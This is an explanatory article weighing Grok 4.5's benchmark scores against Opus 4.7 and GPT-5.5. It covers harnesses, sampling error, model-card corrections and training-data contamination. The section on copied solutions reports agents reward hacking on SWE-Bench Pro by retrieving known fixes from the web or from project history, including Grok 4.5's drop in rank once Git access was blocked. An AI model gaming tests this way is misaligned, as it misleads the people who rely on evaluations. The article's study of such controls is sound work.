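# Grok 4.5's benchmark results against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

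## The claim, the three models and how their scores are produced

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026 after training it jointly with Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. Around the launch, Musk compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The evidence on that comparison is mostly results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Many current benchmarks consist of agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run commands, instead of giving one answer. The comparison here also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because SpaceXAI put it in the launch charts and several early commentators judged Grok 4.5 against it.

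### Musk's wording

Musk's description of the model changed over about ten days. On 28 June, with Grok 4.5 in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, he wrote on X that "Early evals show performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). He didn't specify which version of Opus. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him just before the launch calling Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". (Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, and developers set prices per token.) He first named a version in a later post. The Information and Latent Space's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, first Opus-class model post Cursor acquisition* (2026) both quote him calling the model "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, but much faster".

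The last version is the one worth testing, since "Opus-class" is too vague to test. It is also the most modest, because Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8 by then and Musk was claiming rough parity with the previous release, plus an advantage in speed. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that he said he based the claim on the company's internal assessments, but the quoted post gives no figures from them.

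SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), does not make the same comparison. The only version of Opus it includes is 4.8, which appears in the charts beside GPT-5.5, Anthropic's larger model Fable and the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Cursor's own post, also titled *Introducing Grok 4.5*, does not name any version of Opus in its text. The explicit claim about Opus 4.7 at launch was therefore Musk's. He is SpaceX's chief executive, not an outside observer, but the announcement contains no Opus 4.7 score to check his claim against.

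SpaceXAI's four charts provide only indirect evidence for the claim because they compare Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8, not Opus 4.7. Grok 4.5 won in two and lost in two. If Opus 4.8 is at least as good as Opus 4.7 on a given test, as a successor usually is, though not certainly, a win over Opus 4.8 supports Musk's claim. After a loss, Opus 4.7 could still be worse than Grok 4.5, equal to it or better.

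According to Latent Space's summary of the post, Musk also put usefulness to engineers at Tesla and SpaceX ahead of chasing benchmark scores. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), a blog post from a Tesla accessories shop and so a weak source, quotes the goal as "real-world usefulness, not benchmarks". It also reports that by 11 July Musk was sharing a benchmark chart that ranked Grok 4.5 second to Fable in software engineering. Whatever he meant by "comparable", outsiders have access to benchmarks but not to those engineers' experience.

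### The three models in July 2026

According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Grok 4.5 was the first Grok model since xAI, Musk's AI company, changed its name to SpaceXAI, and it became the default model in Grok Build, the company's coding agent. Musk said the underlying model had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is about three times the size of the model then answering users on X. Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and coding agents work with software. Quartz reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock.

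Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Axios wrote that Opus had been Anthropic's top family "until recently". By the time Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8 and a higher-tier model, Fable 5, which SiliconANGLE described as the company's best. OpenAI had scheduled the wide release of GPT-5.6 for the next day, after a limited release that the Trump administration had requested.

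All three models have since had successors. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 followed within months. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.6 in August, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of Grok 4.7 in September.

### From a task to a score

SpaceXAI's announcement includes a small bug-fixing request as a sample for developers, which a model can complete in a single reply. The task is to fix a JavaScript function that should return the median of a list but has two bugs. The function sorts numbers as text, which puts 10 ahead of 9. It also divides the list's length by two to find the middle, so for a list of three numbers it looks up position 1.5, which does not exist.

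A coding benchmark can make the same kind of problem agentic by placing the faulty function among several hundred files and giving the model only a user's complaint that a report displays the wrong median. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs its steps. The harness sends the model the complaint and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, such as a search of the files for the word "median". The harness runs the search and sends back the result, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

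A script then runs tests that the model normally has not seen, for example by calling the repaired function on the list 10, 9, 2 and checking that it returns 9. In the usual design, the task counts as resolved only if every required test passes, so a nearly correct repair gets no credit. The share of tasks that the model completes correctly at the first attempt is its resolve rate, which benchmark tables often label pass@1. A weak check can inflate this rate. For example, a model could write code that returns the right answer only for the tested lists, and a weak check would accept it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the checks by a shortcut without doing the task.

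The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. One harness may have a dedicated tool for editing files, while another has only a command line. Harnesses also differ in the instructions they put before the task, how long they let a model work, and how they handle a session record that grows too long for the model to take in. Some differences favor particular models. For example, GitHub (2026) found in its internal testing that Grok 4.5 performed especially well when dispatching several tools in parallel, an advantage it would lose in a harness that accepts one command at a time. A model trained with one set of tools may also use an unfamiliar set clumsily.

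SpaceXAI published two sets of results on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, that show how much scores can change. On version 1.0, each model worked in its own maker's harness, and Grok 4.5 resolved 62.0% of the tasks, about 6 points more than Opus 4.8 at 55.75%. For version 1.1, the company DataCurve ran the models in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness that works with models from any developer. Grok 4.5 scored 53% on that version, 6 points less than Opus 4.8 at 59%.

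Grok 4.5's 9-point drop can't be attributed entirely to the harness, because the benchmark version also changed. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable each gained between 2 and 4 points, so the new version was not simply harder. It seems more likely that Grok 4.5 relied more on its own harness than the others did on theirs than that the revised tasks happened to suit it badly, but only running the same benchmark version in both harnesses would settle this.

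Developers let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before and while it acts. More effort usually raises the score but uses more time and tokens. Companies name their settings differently. In Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, Grok 4.5 has low, medium and high effort, with high as the maximum. SpaceXAI's charts show Opus 4.8 and Fable at "max" and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". A table that compares Grok 4.5 at high with Opus at max can therefore be a fair comparison of the models at their highest settings, even though Grok's setting sounds lower.

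However, the models are not compared at equal effort. Each company defines its own effort labels, and by SpaceXAI's count, Grok 4.5 wrote about a quarter as many tokens per task as Opus 4.8 at max on one coding benchmark. This matters because Musk makes claims about both quality and speed, and both have to hold at the same setting. A model that matches Opus 4.7 only at high effort and is much faster only at low effort would not fit his description.

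### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark samples a limited number of tasks from all those its designers could have written, so a resolve rate carries sampling error. If a model resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A hypothetical model that resolves 120 of 200 tasks scores 60%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many tasks. The usual 95% range is roughly two standard errors either side of the score, here 53% to 67%. If a second model scores 65% on a benchmark of the same size, its standard error is nearly the same. If the two results are also independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.8 points, so chance could easily produce a 5-point lead.

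When both models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than comparing their totals, because hard tasks tend to be hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out. This requires the result for each task, but launch charts give only totals.

The formula also assumes that each task succeeds or fails independently of the others, but in real runs a slow server may push dozens of tasks past their time limit one afternoon and none the next day. Models generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same tasks will give a somewhat different total, and a single run can't show how different. The formula doesn't account for the choice of harness either. A benchmark with ten thousand tasks would have a tiny standard error, but two models could still swap ranks in a different harness.

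### Who ran the test

Most scores published at a launch are developer-reported, meaning that a company tests its own model and chooses which benchmark results to publish. The company knows which harness and settings get the best performance from the model, which is useful information for customers who will use the same setup.

The rivals' scores in the same chart may come from different sources. Cursor said in a footnote that it used other companies' reported scores for their models on two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. For a third, SWE-Bench Multilingual, Cursor ran GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI presumably tried to get the best score it could from its own model. Cursor had less reason to spend days tuning GPT-5.5, so a modest score from Cursor's run is weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse.

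Benchmark owners and other outside evaluators usually run all the models themselves, often in one harness. Their results are generally better evidence for comparing different companies' models because the developers don't choose the test conditions. A shared harness may still suit some models more than others, as the DeepSWE figures suggest. Benchmark owners also aren't always independent of the developers. Cursor, which owns CursorBench, helped train Grok 4.5.

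Composite indexes combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. The best known come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. An index depends less on the quirks of any single test, but its compiler has to decide how much each test counts. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 40 on factual questions, and another scores 60 on both. With equal weights they tie at 60. If coding counts double, the first model leads by almost 7 points. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which tests each model in a particular harness, such as Grok 4.5 in Grok Build or GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so its scores reflect both the model and the harness.

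## What SpaceXAI and Cursor published, and what they corrected

SpaceXAI and Cursor published most of their results for Grok 4.5 within two weeks. Both companies posted announcements on 8 July, neither of which included scores for Opus 4.7. On 14 July, SpaceXAI published a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results. The card included one score for Opus 4.7, and a revised version issued on 20 July included five.

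### The announcements of 8 July

All four charts in SpaceXAI's announcement cover coding. In DeepSWE 1.0, DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, a model changes the code of an existing project, and in Terminal-Bench 2.1 it works from a command line. Every chart includes Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and two also include GLM 5.2. Fable 5 came first in every chart, and GPT-5.5 beat Grok 4.5 in three of them, once by a tenth of a point. SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 "exceeds comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks is therefore true only if "comparable" excludes the strongest models. Outside coding, the company claimed first place on a legal benchmark but gave no score.

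Cursor reported results on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers similar repair tasks in several programming languages. It left out its own test, CursorBench, and explained why in a footnote.

Neither company released a model card that day. According to Handy AI's newsletter review *Model Drop* (2026), xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

### The model card of 14 July

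SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) compares Grok 4.5 with rival models on 18 tests. It also reports results for biological and chemical knowledge, refusals and other behavior, but only for Grok 4.5.

| Type | In the 14 July card | Added on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | APEX-SWE, DeepSWE 1.0 and 1.1, FalseClaimBench, ProgramBench, SWE-Atlas-QnA, SWE-Bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Marathon, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierSWE |
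| Physical engineering | None | EEBench, 3DCodeBench, CAD-Bench |
| Office work | GDPval-AA, τ-bench (banking) | None |
| AI research and data | MTS Eval, RelBench | None |
| Search and facts | Single-turn hallucination, DeepSearchQA | None |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym, HackerBench | None |
| Grok 4.5 only | Biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm, bias, honesty, sycophancy | None |

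Opus 4.8 appears in all 18 comparisons, GPT-5.5 in 16 and Fable 5 in nine. Some charts also include Anthropic's Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 or the older Grok 4.3. Opus 4.7 appears only in the DeepSWE 1.0 comparison, where Grok 4.5 led it by about 22 points. Each model ran in its own maker's harness, which seems to have favored Grok 4.5.

### The revision of 20 July

SpaceXAI's revised *Model Card* (2026) is still dated 14 July on its title page, with the revision date below. It doesn't list the changes, so readers have to compare the two versions line by line to find them.

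The most useful change for testing Musk's claim is the addition of Opus 4.7 scores on SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Marathon, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on these four tests and on DeepSWE 1.0, by 0.4 to 22 points. These results are the most direct support for the claim in either version of the card, but they cover only coding and cybersecurity, and SpaceXAI chose which of its comparisons to extend. It also took some of the Opus 4.7 scores from other organizations, including Artificial Analysis, which ran DeepSWE 1.0, and Anthropic, whose documentation supplied the CyberGym score. Among the new entries, Opus 4.7 has exactly the same Terminal-Bench score as Opus 4.8, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

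SpaceXAI also changed figures it had already published. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a test of connecting software systems and diagnosing their failures, fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Grok 4.5's score stayed at 51.2%, so Fable 5's lead shrank from 14 points to less than 4. SpaceXAI didn't explain the change, but it added a note crediting the results to Mercor, the company behind the test. The 65.5% was probably an error or came from a different run. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, published in August, contains newer Mercor results with a gap of about 5 points, much closer to the revised figures.

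The revision also labels Fable 5 "with fallback" on most tests. This probably means another model answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. The label alone can't explain the drop on APEX-SWE, since Fable 5's other scores barely changed.

The 14 July card listed Grok 4.3 at 44% on DeepSWE 1.1, but the revision lists that score under GLM 5.2. SpaceXAI's launch announcement had already reported 44% for GLM 5.2, so the company almost certainly put the wrong model name in the card.

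The revision drops GPT-5.5's 65% score on FalseClaimBench, SpaceXAI's internal test of whether agents report their work honestly. That score had been second to Grok 4.5's 84%, so removing it widened the visible gap between Grok 4.5 and the next model from 19 points to 25. SpaceXAI may have found a fault in the GPT-5.5 run, but the revision doesn't mention one.

The strangest change is on DeepSearchQA, a test of questions that require combining the results of several searches. On 14 July GPT-5.5 had 87.8%, Grok 4.5 had 85.3% and Opus 4.8 had 84.8%. In the revision GPT-5.5 is gone, Opus 4.8 has 40.7% and Grok 4.5 has 38.4%. Those are the two models' scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases, which appears one page earlier. Both models are very unlikely to have repeated their RelBench scores to the decimal, so SpaceXAI probably pasted the RelBench figures into the wrong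 chart. The Grok 4.6 card supports this explanation because it restores all three original figures. The 14 July scores are therefore the ones to use.

Opus 4.8's CyberGym score rose from 0.0% to 78.1%. SpaceXAI had noted beside the original zero that Anthropic's models refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities, so the score did not measure Opus 4.8's ability. For the revision, the company took rivals' scores from their developers' documents, using results without safeguards where it could. Grok 4.5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 80 points to about 2.

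Smaller edits also affect how to read the charts. On APEX-SWE, SpaceXAI kept Opus 4.8's score but changed its effort label from "max" to "high". The chart had appeared to compare models at their top settings, but Opus had run below its maximum effort. SpaceXAI also added a footnote on Terminal-Bench explaining that scores for rival models came from their developers or from leaderboards. The 14 July wording could have led readers to assume that every model ran in Grok Build.

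The errors don't all favor Grok 4.5. The zero on CyberGym made Grok 4.5 look better against Opus 4.8, while the higher APEX-SWE score for Fable 5 and the misplaced RelBench figures made it look worse. That fits hasty editing better than an attempt to mislead. Still, the errors are a reason to check any single figure in the card against the benchmark owner's results. Outsiders have no such results to check for internal tests such as FalseClaimBench. SpaceXAI later improved its practice by opening the Grok 4.6 card, as revised on 17 August, with a list of changes.

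### The CursorBench contamination

CursorBench's tasks are ambiguous, span several files and come from real sessions in Cursor's editor, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks include finding bugs, restructuring code, planning, and reviewing changes. BestHub's *Cursor’s Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings*, a brief secondary account, adds that Cursor draws tasks from internal codebases to keep them out of models' training data. Outsiders can't download that code, so their models are less likely to have seen it.

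This protection failed for Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train. Cursor disclosed in the second footnote of its launch post that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. It wrote that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, that "the exact impact is unclear", and that it had removed the data for future models. Cursor left CursorBench out of its launch results for that reason and because it was preparing a larger update.

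Cursor did not give the snapshot's date, which partly determines how much it helped. For example, if a task asks for a change that Cursor's engineers made in March, an April snapshot would contain that change, and the model might partly reproduce it from memory. A February snapshot would not contain the solution, but the model could still have learned where the relevant files are and how they fit together. Handy AI wrote that the training set had memorized the answers, which goes further than Cursor's disclosure.

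Cursor was not consistent about the exclusion. Its forum announcement, *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, doesn't mention the problem. On 12 July, its product page, *Grok 4.5*, still had CursorBench in the caption of its results chart, perhaps left over from an earlier version. By late July, Cursor had added Grok 4.5 to the public CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard with a score of 66.7% at high effort, compared with 62.3% for Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and 58.4% for GPT-5.5. Cursor marked the Grok scores with an asterisk and repeated the warning below the table. But in the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI used the 66.7% score as a baseline for the new model's improvement without the warning.

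The leaderboard has no score for Opus 4.7. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of 64.8% for Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 on an earlier version of the test. The Opus 4.7 score can't be used to confirm Musk's "roughly comparable", because Grok 4.5's 66.7% comes from a different set of tasks. Cursor added new kinds of problems in version 3.2, and GPT-5.5 scored about 6 points lower on it. Grok 4.5's score is also contaminated.

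The leaderboard provides one piece of weak evidence about the size of the advantage. Grok 4.5 scored 63.5% at low effort, only about 3 points less than at high effort, while Opus 4.8 gained 9 points between its lowest and highest settings and GPT-5.5 gained 12. A model trained on a codebase should need less effort to explore it, so contamination could explain Grok 4.5's small gain. But Grok 4.5 wrote only about a quarter more tokens at high effort than at low, so the settings may differ too little to change the score much.

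A clean score for Grok 4.5 would be more conclusive, but Cursor hasn't published one. Its leaderboards for CursorBench 4.0 and 4.1 include Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

Cursor deserves credit for the disclosure. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the snapshot, and the company gave up a launch result on which its model would probably have beaten Opus 4.8. Handy AI's reviewer also credited the company, but concluded that the launch had "forfeited the benefit of the doubt on every chart it published". That conclusion goes too far, because the snapshot contained Cursor's own code, which would give no obvious help on tests built from other projects. Outside companies also ran some of the tests, including both versions of DeepSWE.

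The incident does make other leaks more likely, though, because Cursor should have recognized material from its own benchmark more easily than from anyone else's, and it still missed this. In the launch announcement, SpaceXAI described removing duplicates, scoring data quality and selecting data by subject, but it did not describe any screening for benchmark tasks there or in either version of the card. Scale AI published SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, before the January 2026 cutoff for Grok 4.5's pretraining data, so some of its public tasks could have entered that data. Rivals that trained on data from the same period face the same problem, so a leak of those tasks would not necessarily favor Grok 4.5. It makes sense to give more weight to newer tests and to tests with private tasks.

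### The less prominent tests

Six other tests in the cards get little attention elsewhere. The DeepSearchQA figures below are from 14 July. SpaceXAI plotted EEBench and MTS Eval without exact numbers in July, so those scores come from the Grok 4.6 card.

| Test | What the model does | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Designs circuits and other hardware | 50.9% | 51.4% | 42.3% |
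| 3DCodeBench | Writes code that builds 3D objects | 49.8% | 47.0% | Not shown |
| CAD-Bench | Designs adjustable 3D parts | 88.1% | 88.2% | Not shown |
| RelBench | Makes predictions from linked database tables | 38.4% | 40.7% | Not shown |
| MTS Eval | Does tasks from SpaceXAI's own model development | 57.1% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | Answers questions through repeated searches | 85.3% | 84.8% | 87.8% |

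Grok 4.5 scores within 3 points of Opus 4.8 on all six benchmarks. None of the six comparisons includes Opus 4.7, so they support Musk's claim only indirectly.

Musk emphasized usefulness to his own engineers, and MTS Eval comes closest to measuring it. Its tasks include debugging training infrastructure and finding reward hacking in training runs. But SpaceXAI wrote the tasks and ran the models in Grok Build, which probably helped its own model. The test also has only 29 tasks. GPT-5.5 refused one, and SpaceXAI left that task out of its score. If each task were graded pass or fail and each model tried it once, a score near 57% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Grok 4.5's 1.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 would then be too small to be meaningful, and even its 11-point lead over GPT-5.5 could be chance.

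The CAD-Bench results show why small gaps are weak evidence. In July, Grok 4.5 trailed Opus 4.8 by a tenth of a point and led GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.5, by about 3 points. The Grok 4.6 card lists Grok 4.5 at 83.7%, more than 4 points below its July score and behind GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI credited the August results to gNucleus, the test's owner, but didn't explain the drop.

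EEBench is better evidence because atopile, the company that owns it, ran the evaluations, and the card includes both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 scored half a point below Opus 4.8 and almost 9 points above GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI wrote that the rival models in the August results ran in their own developers' harnesses.

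## Coding scores reported by SpaceXAI and Cursor

Apart from DeepSWE, which outside companies ran, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5 directly with Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Marathon and CyberGym. It compared Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.5 but not with Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Multilingual and ProgramBench. The scores below come from the 20 July revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

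| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Source of the rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 64.3% | 58.6% | Their developers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% | 83.4% | Their developers or leaderboards |
| SWE-Marathon | 29% | 16% | 12% | Not stated |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0% | Not shown | 77.8% | Cursor |
| ProgramBench | 57.2% | Not shown | 60.2% | Not stated |
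| CyberGym | 80.4% | 73.1% | 73.7% | Their developers |

Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.7 on all four tests that include both, and beat GPT-5.5 on four of the six. Some of these leads are smaller than the score differences caused by how each company ran the test.

### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, draws its tasks from the history of real software projects. Each task is based on two consecutive saved versions of a project, where the second fixes a problem or adds a feature. The agent gets the older version, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and the names of any new functions the tests call. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

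A script then runs tests that failed on the old version, to check that the patch works, and tests that already passed, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. Both groups must pass. The reference solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average, so these tasks are larger than the median function described earlier.

The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks, but Scale AI keeps 1,134 of them private, including 276 built from code that it bought from startups. Developers normally report results on the public set of 731 tasks. On a set of that size, Grok 4.5's score has a standard error of

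$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.647 \times 0.353}{731}} \approx 0.0177$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. Opus 4.7's standard error is almost the same. If the two results are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points:

$$SE_{gap} \approx \sqrt{1.77^2 + 1.77^2} \approx 2.5$$

Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.4 points, but the 95% range for the true difference runs from a 4.5-point lead for Opus 4.7 to a 5.3-point lead for Grok 4.5.

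Grok 4.5's score corresponds to 473 solved tasks and Opus 4.7's to 470. A three-task lead is too small to be statistically significant, even in a task-by-task comparison. The lead would be clearest if Grok 4.5 solved every task that Opus 4.7 solved and three more. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those three tasks would be like a coin flip, and three flips all land the same way one time in four.

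Grok 4.5's lead over Opus 4.7 is therefore not meaningful, but a tie is consistent with Musk's claim of rough parity. Its 6.1-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about 2.4 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

The models were tested under different conditions, although these calculations assume the conditions were the same. Cursor said at launch that the SWE-Bench Pro scores for other companies' models were self-reported. Anthropic gave the same scores, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, when it released Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. SpaceXAI says its results came from "a fixed agent scaffold" (another term for a harness), but this is very unlikely to be true of every model in its chart.

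OpenAI's figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 731, since 428 would round to 58.5% and 429 to 58.7%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs or left out some tasks.

Some of the tasks are also faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In two reviews of the flagged tasks, OpenAI researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

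OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. OpenAI has a stake in the results, because GPT-5.5 came last of the six models in SpaceXAI's chart. But anyone can check a fault like the missing space, and the two reviews broadly agree. There is no obvious reason why the broken tasks would favor either Grok 4.5 or Opus 4.7, but a lead of three tasks looks even less meaningful when more than 200 may be faulty. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, noted in September that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no SWE-Bench Pro scores.

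### Controls against copied solutions

Another weakness of a benchmark made from old bugs is that the fixes already exist. An agent can reward hack by looking up a fix online if it has internet access, or by finding it in the project's full history if the harness provides that.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post on Cursor's site, measured how often this happens. An auditing agent read the records of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the known fix. Opus 4.8 usually found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. Less often, it searched the project's history for a later version that contained the fix.

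Models sometimes worked out that a bug had already been fixed. In one task about jq, a command-line tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Cursor built a stricter harness that removes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. The harness also blocks the internet, except for a list of sites from which the agent may download software packages the project needs. In this harness, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The finding is more credible because Cursor had no reason to exaggerate a result that made its own product look bad.

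For many of the tasks in the auditor's 63%, Opus 4.8 seems to have copied a fix that it could have written itself. Its score fell to 73%, but it would have fallen to about 32% if the model had failed every task for which it had looked up the answer. Jain also found that models hacked more when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

Other tests suggest that these controls matter for Grok 4.5 in particular. On a benchmark run by the software company Superconductor, Grok 4.5 in Cursor ranked first until the company blocked access to solutions through Git, which stores a project's history. It then fell to eighth. At a lower effort setting, it fell to a tie for third. Both configurations were among those that had retrieved the most solutions. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a personal blog, that GLM 5.2, which appears in SpaceXAI's SWE-Bench Pro chart, lost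 21.48 points under similar controls.

SpaceXAI noted that it ran SWE-Bench Pro with reward-hacking controls, and it linked to Jain's post. Grok 4.5 would probably have scored higher without the controls. But SpaceXAI can't have applied them to the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, so the chart compares models tested under different rules.

Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Cursor's strict harness, higher than the 69.2% Anthropic reported, so using that harness doesn't necessarily make Grok 4.5 look worse than it should. If Grok 4.5 ran in it too, it trails Opus 4.8 by about 8 points on a like-for-like basis, instead of the 4.5 in the chart. Jain gives no SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus 4.7, but if it gained as much from Cursor's harness as Opus 4.8 did, it would score about 68% and lead Grok 4.5 by about 3 points. This is a guess from a single model, but it shows that the choice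 of harness could easily change which of the two ranks higher.

### SWE-Bench Multilingual

This test uses the same kind of task and grading on a wider range of programming languages. It has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, including C, Java, PHP and Rust, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on another AI model. Grok 4.5's lead over GPT-5.5 is 0.2 points, less than one task is worth, so the two models effectively tied. Opus 4.8 scored 84.4%.

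SpaceXAI doesn't show Opus 4.7 on this test, although Cursor had measured it. Jain lists each model's score in the standard harness and in the strict one:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% |

GPT-5.5's 77.8% in the model card matches its score in the standard harness. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor says which harness was used for Grok 4.5. If it was also the standard one, Grok 4.5's score should be compared with Opus 4.7's 84.8%, which is almost 7 points higher, or about 2.1 standard errors. If it was the strict harness, Grok 4.5 trails Opus 4.7 by only 2.5 points, which is well within chance, and leads GPT-5.5 by 3.6.

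Opus 4.7 scores higher either way. The aggregator AI Stats lists it at 80.5%, close to Cursor's strict result. In its revision, SpaceXAI added Opus 4.7 to four charts, and Grok 4.5 won all four. It left Opus 4.7 out of this chart, where Opus 4.7 would probably have beaten Grok 4.5. There may be an innocent reason, such as a lack of time, but the omission makes the published comparisons more one-sided than the evidence.

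### Terminal-Bench 2.1

In Terminal-Bench, the agent works on a computer through typed commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task as a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. Tasks include compiling code, training a model, configuring a system and repairing a broken environment. The tests check whether the agent completed the task, and the score is the share of attempts that pass.

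Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*. Some had depended on outside software that later changed, some had limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not interchangeable.

SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Both scores match the model card.

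The 78.9% for Opus 4.7 looks wrong. The AI Track's *Claude Opus 4.8 Launches With Better Agentic Coding* reports 66.1% for Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.6% for Opus 4.8. On the older version, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* by the testing firm Vals AI shows a much smaller gap, with Opus 4.7 at 68.54% and Opus 4.8 at 70.04% in the same harness. The two models may have tied to the decimal in some other run, but SpaceXAI more likely copied Opus 4.8's score into the wrong row.

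The mistake, if it is one, works against SpaceXAI by understating Grok 4.5's lead over Opus 4.7. Subtracting The AI Track's 8.5-point gap between the two Opus models from Opus 4.8's leaderboard score puts Opus 4.7 at about 70% in Claude Code. Grok 4.5 would then lead it by about 13 points, not 4.4. Using the 66.1% directly would give a lead of 17 points, but that exaggerates the difference because Opus 4.8 also scored lower in that comparison than on the leaderboard.

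The choice of harness makes the other comparisons hard to read. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collected several scores for the same models:

| Model | In the model card | Other published scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 88.0% from OpenAI; about 81% from Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% from Anthropic |
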